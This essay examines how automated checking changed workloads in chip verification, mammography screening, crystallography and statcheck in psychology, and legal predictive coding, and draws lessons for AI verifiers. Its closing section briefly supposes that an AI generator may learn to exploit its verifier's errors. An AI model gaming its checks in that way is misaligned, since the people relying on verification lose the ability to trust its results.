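In some fields, people automated part of the checking decades before AI could draft a contract or propose a drug. When a check takes less time or money, people may keep the savings, or they may produce more work that needs checking. Records from chip design, breast screening, published science and legal document review help show which happened. For each field, we can ask what people were checking, what ground truth they had, how the time or money needed per check changed, how the volume of work changed, and what people still had to do.

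### Chip design

Engineers describe a new chip in code. Because making the first samples is slow and expensive, they look for mistakes beforehand. The traditional method is simulation, in which a program works out what the chip would do with chosen inputs. Engineers compare the results with a reference model, a simpler program that describes the intended behaviour. They treat that model as the ground truth until they can test the first chips directly.

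Simulation covers very little of what a chip can do. Before Intel launched the Pentium 4 in 2000, it simulated about 238 billion of the chip's clock cycles, which a real chip running at 1 GHz completes in four minutes.

Rare faults can therefore go undetected. In 1994 a professor, Thomas Nicely, pointed out that Intel's Pentium sometimes got divisions slightly wrong. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) reports that 16 entries were missing from a lookup table and that five of them caused the errors. Only about one in 9 billion values triggered the bug. Intel announced a charge of $475 million. Its presentation *Chips with Confidence* (2016) cites a 2003 estimate that a similar mistake could by then cost $12 billion because the company was selling many more chips.

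Intel has concentrated on formal checking of arithmetic ever since, according to Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021). Formal tools, somewhat like proof assistants, show that a circuit gives the right answer for every possible input. Engineers recorded 7,855 faults in the Pentium 4 before manufacture, and formal tools found over 100 of them. The engineers believed that all their other checks before manufacture would have missed about 20 of the faults the formal tools found. One fault in multiplication affected about one in 5 × 10^20 random pairs of numbers, so testing a billion random pairs a second would take about 16,000 years, on average, to hit it once.

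Intel replaced most simulation with formal proof when checking the part of the Core i7 that carries out calculations. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*, by Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, estimates that the work took about 20 person-years, with a team about as large as a testing team or slightly larger. Repeating the checks after each change took a fraction of the computing that simulation would have used.

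Three faults still reached the first manufactured chips, fewer than from any other part of the design. One escaped because the formal specification was incomplete, and another because nobody had checked that piece of logic yet. In the third, the circuit correctly followed the rules for communicating with another part of the chip, but the rules gave the wrong result. A better proof tool wouldn't have caught the first or third fault, because those were mistakes about what to check for.

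Automating checks didn't reduce the total work of verification, because companies went on to design more complicated chips. The best long record of this comes from a series of industry surveys, most of them by the Wilson Research Group. Mentor Graphics, which sold verification tools, sponsored the surveys at first, and Siemens took over after buying Mentor. According to the *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* from Verification Academy, Siemens' training site, the sponsor designs the questions and analyses the answers. Siemens has an interest in showing that verification is hard, but the surveys could still show a trend if they exaggerated the difficulty by the same amount every time.

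| Survey | Project time spent on verification | Chips that worked first time |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 46% | – |
| 2012 | 56% | 30–33% |
| 2016 | 55% | 30–33% |
| 2020 | – | 32% |
| 2022 | – | 24% |
| 2024 | – | 14% |
| 2026 | About half | 5% |

The figures for project time come from Foster's *Trends in Functional Verification* and Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study*. Another Siemens article gives 49% for 2007, so the rise may have been smaller than it looks. Either way, verification took about half of project time in 2007 and still does, after almost two decades of better tools and faster computers.

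Staffing changed more. Foster reports that between 2007 and 2016, the average project's peak staffing rose from 7.8 to 10.5 designers and from 4.8 to 11.6 verification engineers. Designers also spent nearly half their time on verification. Counting that time, verification took the equivalent of about 8 people in 2007 and more than 16 in 2016, while design rose only from about 4 to between 5 and 6.

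The growth in verification staff then seems to have slowed. Siemens' *Part 8* reports that the number of verification engineers grew by an average of 6.2% a year between 2007 and 2022. That implies just under 12 per project in 2022, hardly more than in 2016.

For about ten years, roughly a third of chips worked the first time, even as designs became much more complex. Verification Academy's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification* records one exception, 26% in 2018. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* interprets this stability and the later decline as signs that verification kept up with complexity for years but no longer does. Failures increasingly arise where hardware, software and power management interact, even though each part may have passed its own checks.

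The decline needs careful interpretation. The surveys changed how they recruited participants in 2024, so Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* warns against comparing exact figures from before and after the change. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* reports a fall from 14.4% to 5% between two surveys that recruited in the same way. But only 320 participants in 2026 worked on this kind of chip, so 5% is about 16 people, and unusually many participants worked on processors and AI accelerators.

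Needing a second attempt is also less of a failure than it used to be. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* reports that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four attempts. An executive at Cadence, another toolmaker, told the magazine that some companies had gone from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year, but that nobody was hiring enough staff to keep up. Making checks easier can't keep the queue short if companies respond by making more chips.

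People still write the specifications and track down the causes of failures. In Foster's 2016 data, verification engineers spent 39% of their time on debugging, more than on any other task. AI has begun to help with this. According to Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification*, 82.8% of participants in 2026 used AI beyond trials, under a broad definition that includes older machine learning, but only 9.0% used it throughout verification.

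### Breast screening

In breast screening, radiologists examine X-rays of women who have no symptoms and recall those whose scans look suspicious. A false pass is a missed cancer, and a false rejection is the recall of a healthy woman. Further tests, including biopsies, soon show whether a recalled woman has cancer. But doctors may discover a missed cancer only later, as an "interval cancer" diagnosed before the next screening, so part of the ground truth takes about two years to collect.

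US regulators approved the first computer-aided detection (CAD) software for mammograms in 1998. It marked suspicious spots so that the radiologist could look at them again. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* reports that public health insurance covered it by 2002 and that American clinics used it on 74% of mammograms in 2008.

Fenton and colleagues (2007) found that computer-aided detection (CAD) made mammography less accurate. They analysed 429,345 mammograms from 43 clinics, seven of which adopted CAD during the study. NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, reports that specificity, the share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared, fell from 90.2% to 87.2% after adoption. Out of 1,000 healthy women, radiologists would have recalled 128 for further tests instead of 98. Contemporary OB/GYN's *Computer-aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy*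 adds that biopsies rose by 19.7%, while the rate of cancer detection didn't change.

By 2015, clinics had been paying for computer-aided detection (CAD) software for over a decade. Lehman and colleagues (2015) repeated the comparison with more than 600,000 digital mammograms to check whether old film or inexperience with the software had caused the earlier problem. Radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without it, a difference that could have been due to chance.

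Computer-aided detection (CAD) software, which marks suspicious areas on mammograms, raised far too many false alarms. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 old cases with and without CAD. The software put an average of 2.8 marks on each case and marked 82% of the cases without cancer. With its help, the radiologists spotted cancer in 42% of readings instead of 32%, but all 19 also flagged more women for further tests.

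About a quarter of the women in that test had cancer, far more than in ordinary screening. Suppose 5 women in 1,000 have a cancer that a radiologist could find, and the software marks all five. At the test's false-alarm rate, it also marks 816 of the 995 healthy women, or about 163 healthy women for each woman with cancer. A radiologist who dismisses that many false marks may well dismiss a correct one too.

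CAD also couldn't save work the way American clinics used it, because one radiologist usually read each scan and then had to consider the software's marks too. In much of Europe two radiologists read every scan, so software could replace one of them. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), a British trial with 31,057 women, tested this. One radiologist with CAD found 87.2% of the cancers and two radiologists found 87.7%, although the single reader called slightly more women back for more tests. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* (Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2012) reviewed all the studies and still found the evidence insufficient. The old software may have been good enough to replace a second reader, even though it didn't help a radiologist reading alone.

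The clearest success came in a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported mammography screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*).

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
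| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Earlier results from the trial had shown a 44% cut in reading work, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

Both the software and the way radiologists worked with it had changed since the first generation. Engineers had mostly programmed the old software to look for features that people chose, such as clusters of bright specks. Newer systems use large collections of mammograms with known outcomes to learn which patterns matter. In the trial, as Lund University explains, the AI marked suspicious findings and gave each scan a risk score that determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. The software could now remove human work as well as add to it. The trial tested both changes together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

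Readings per woman fell from two to about 1.12, but a radiologist still read every scan. The saving therefore can't exceed 50% unless health services let AI clear some scans by itself.

The gain in accuracy is also hard to interpret. The rates in the table imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Despite these 1.4 extra detections, only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women appeared over the next two years, and that difference could be due to chance. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. AI probably caught some dangerous cancers early, but other cancers it found may never have harmed the women who had them. Longer follow-up would help distinguish the two groups.

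The number of scans depends on how many women a health service invites, so reducing the time needed to read them doesn't automatically increase that number. Radiologists can spend the time saved on other patients, which matters because breast radiologists are scarce. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that the researchers see staff shortages as a particular reason to use AI.

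### Published science

A chemist who works out a crystal's structure publishes a file listing the positions of its atoms. In the 1990s the International Union of Crystallography introduced a standard format for these files, and later a program called checkCIF that tests them. The program checks for problems such as atoms that are implausibly close together or symmetry the chemist overlooked. It sorts its alerts by seriousness, and the union's journals expect authors to correct or explain the worst ones.

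The ground truth here is partly geometry and partly accumulated knowledge about crystals. A real crystal can be unusual, so an alert doesn't prove there is a mistake, and a file without alerts can still be wrong. In 2010 the editors of one of the union's journals, *Acta Crystallographica Section E*, announced that at least 70 structures it had published were fraudulent. The culprits had used genuine measurements but replaced some of the atoms with others, and the false structures had passed the journal's checks. Better checks later helped to expose them. Once a check takes almost no effort to run, editors can run each new version on everything they have already published, which they could never ask referees to do.

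Crystallography kept growing despite the checking. The Cambridge Structural Database, the main archive for crystal structures of carbon-containing compounds, took from 1965 to 2009 to reach 500,000 structures and ten more years to reach a million. Faster instruments and computers were probably the main cause of the faster growth, but referees could hardly have examined every file by hand at that rate.

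In psychology, a program called statcheck does an even simpler check. Papers usually report a statistical test with the test result, the degrees of freedom (which depend on the sample size) and the p-value. Statcheck finds these numbers in the text and recalculates the p-value from the other two. For example, a t-test with a result of 2.20 and 28 degrees of freedom has a p-value of about 0.036. If the paper gives 0.01 instead, at least one of the three numbers is wrong.

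Nuijten and colleagues (2016) ran statcheck on more than 250,000 p-values from papers published in eight psychology journals between 1985 and 2013. About half of the papers had at least one inconsistency. In one paper in eight, an inconsistency might have changed whether a result counted as statistically significant. Referees had missed these errors, although anyone with a statistics program could have found them.

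Two journals later began using statcheck during peer review. Nuijten and Wicherts (2024) compared them with two similar journals that hadn't, using more than 7,000 articles. Inconsistencies fell much more steeply in the journals that used the program. The journals chose for themselves whether to adopt it, and Nuijten helped develop statcheck, so a randomised trial by other researchers would be stronger evidence. The result is plausible, though, because authors can easily correct these mistakes once they know about them.

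Neither program saves referees much time. Few referees recalculated p-values before statcheck, so it mostly added a new check. It reads only results in a standard format, and it can't check whether the experiment was sensible or the data were real, so an invented dataset passes if its numbers agree. A referee still has to judge the rest of the paper, which takes most of the time.

### Legal document review

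In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. Lawyers then search a company's emails and files for these documents and hold back any that are confidential between lawyer and client. The closest thing to a correct answer is the judgment of a senior lawyer who knows the case, and good lawyers often disagree about whether a document is relevant.

The first attempt to automate this was keyword search, and it failed without the lawyers noticing. Blair and Maron (1985) studied a case with about 40,000 documents. The lawyers believed their searches had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. The researchers sampled documents that the searches had not returned and estimated the true figure at about 20%. The searches missed so many because people had described the same events in too many different words.

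In predictive coding, which came into use around 2010, a lawyer labels some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and software learns from the labels to rank the rest. The ranking improves as the lawyer labels more documents. At the end, lawyers read a random sample of the documents they are about to discard to estimate how many relevant ones they have missed.

Grossman and Cormack (2011) compared this kind of review with having people read every document, using five sets of requests for documents from the energy company Enron.

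| | Computer-assisted | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found | 76.7% | 59.3% |
| Share of selected documents that were relevant | 84.7% | 31.7% |

People had to read only 1.9% of the documents in the computer-assisted reviews. Cormack's own team did four of the five reviews, so ordinary users of commercial software might do worse. The result still undermined the assumption that reviews are most accurate when people read every document.

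How much this saves depends on the number of documents. Suppose a reviewer is paid $50 an hour and reads 50 documents in that time. Reading a million documents costs $1 million, while reading 1.9% of them costs $19,000, plus the software and the senior lawyer's time. But if the collection grows fiftyfold, reading 1.9% of it costs $950,000, almost as much as reading all of the original million.

Collections did grow enormously. Blair and Maron's case had about 40,000 documents, and the 2012 lawsuit in which a US judge first approved predictive coding involved around 3 million emails. Two cases are too few to measure the trend, but its direction is clear. Email and cheap storage caused most of the growth, and much of it came before predictive coding. Lawyers adopted the new tools largely because they could no longer afford to read everything.

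Adoption also had to wait for courts to accept the method, because a party that uses an unfamiliar one risks a dispute over whether it has met its duties. In 2015 the same judge wrote that courts now let any party use predictive coding if it wants to. Lawyers still label the examples, decide which documents are confidential, and sign a statement that the search was reasonable.

### How the four cases compare

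| | Chip design | Breast screening | Published science | Legal review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people checked | Designs, before manufacture | Scans, for signs of cancer | Crystal structures and p-values | Documents, for relevance |
| Ground truth | Specifications, then the finished chip | Biopsies, then interval cancers | Arithmetic and known chemistry | A senior lawyer's verdicts on samples |
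| Cost of one check | Fell greatly | Rose with CAD, later fell by almost half | Fell to almost nothing | Fell greatly |
| Volume of work | Grew about as fast as the tools until around 2020, then faster | Set by invitations | Grew, mostly for other reasons | Grew, mostly for other reasons |
| What people still did | Write specifications and debug | Read every scan and decide whom to recall | Judge alerts and the rest of the paper | Label examples, protect confidential documents, sign |

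Automation removed the limit on checking most completely for p-values, where an exact rule covers the whole check and a journal can test every paper. The rest of peer review stayed as slow as before. Predictive coding removed most of the reading needed for a given set of documents, and AI removed almost half of the reading needed for a given number of mammograms.

Chip designers were able to use faster checking to build more ambitious products. If each check takes a tenth of the time but a new design needs ten times as many checks, the project spends as much time on checking as before. Automation has still helped, because customers get a much better chip. But checking remains a bottleneck by the usual measure, the share of project time it takes. AI-written software seems more likely to follow the pattern of chip design than that of breast screening, because companies can always ask for more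 features, and review queues have already grown where firms use coding agents.

Early automation disappointed in both screening and legal review, and in both fields people relied on it before anyone had measured how well it worked. Lawyers trusted keyword searches because they couldn't see the documents the searches missed. Clinics adopted CAD because regulators had approved it and insurers paid for it, and the first very large study of its effects came nine years after approval. The number of companies that use an AI verifier today is therefore weak evidence that it works. The same history is also a reason not to give up on an approach after one bad generation of tools. The Swedish trial began in 2021, although someone in 2015 could reasonably have concluded from two huge studies that computers don't help radiologists find breast cancer.

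### How far the comparison reaches

Four cases are too few to establish how often automated checking removes a bottleneck. Even if they were a random sample and checking had stopped limiting work in all four, that could still be true of only about half of all fields. In fact, the sample isn't random, and the outcomes differed. These four fields have good records because many people cared about the result and somebody could eventually establish the truth. Fields where nobody can tell whether a check worked leave few such records, and the future of AI verifiers is hardest to predict in those fields.

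These cases show several ways automation can affect checking. Making checks easier can leave the total amount of checking unchanged, a tool can fail in one role and work in another, and people often keep the parts of the job that no tool covers. A forecast that leaves out any of these possibilities is too simple, but the cases don't show which will dominate when AI checks a business strategy.

AI verifiers also differ from these tools in ways that could speed up checking. Each of the older tools did one job and took specialists years to build. A general AI model can check both contracts and proofs, so improving one model can make checking easier in many fields at once. It can also attempt checks that statcheck doesn't do and referees must, such as whether an experiment supports its conclusion.

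Other differences make AI verifiers harder to trust. Statcheck applies the same rule to every paper, so researchers can document where it fails. An AI model's errors vary with the task and even with the wording of the request, so someone has to measure them again for each use. The older tools also mostly checked things that didn't adapt to them, such as tumours. The fraudulent crystal structures are the only clear example in the four cases of people producing false work that got past the checks. An AI generator, however, can learn to exploit its verifier's errors, and may share its blind spots from the start.

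Slow feedback is also a bigger problem for general AI models, because developers replace them every few months. The Swedish trial took almost five years from enrolling its first women to publishing its results on interval cancers. If a trial of an AI verifier took that long, hardly anyone would still be using the verifier when the results were published.
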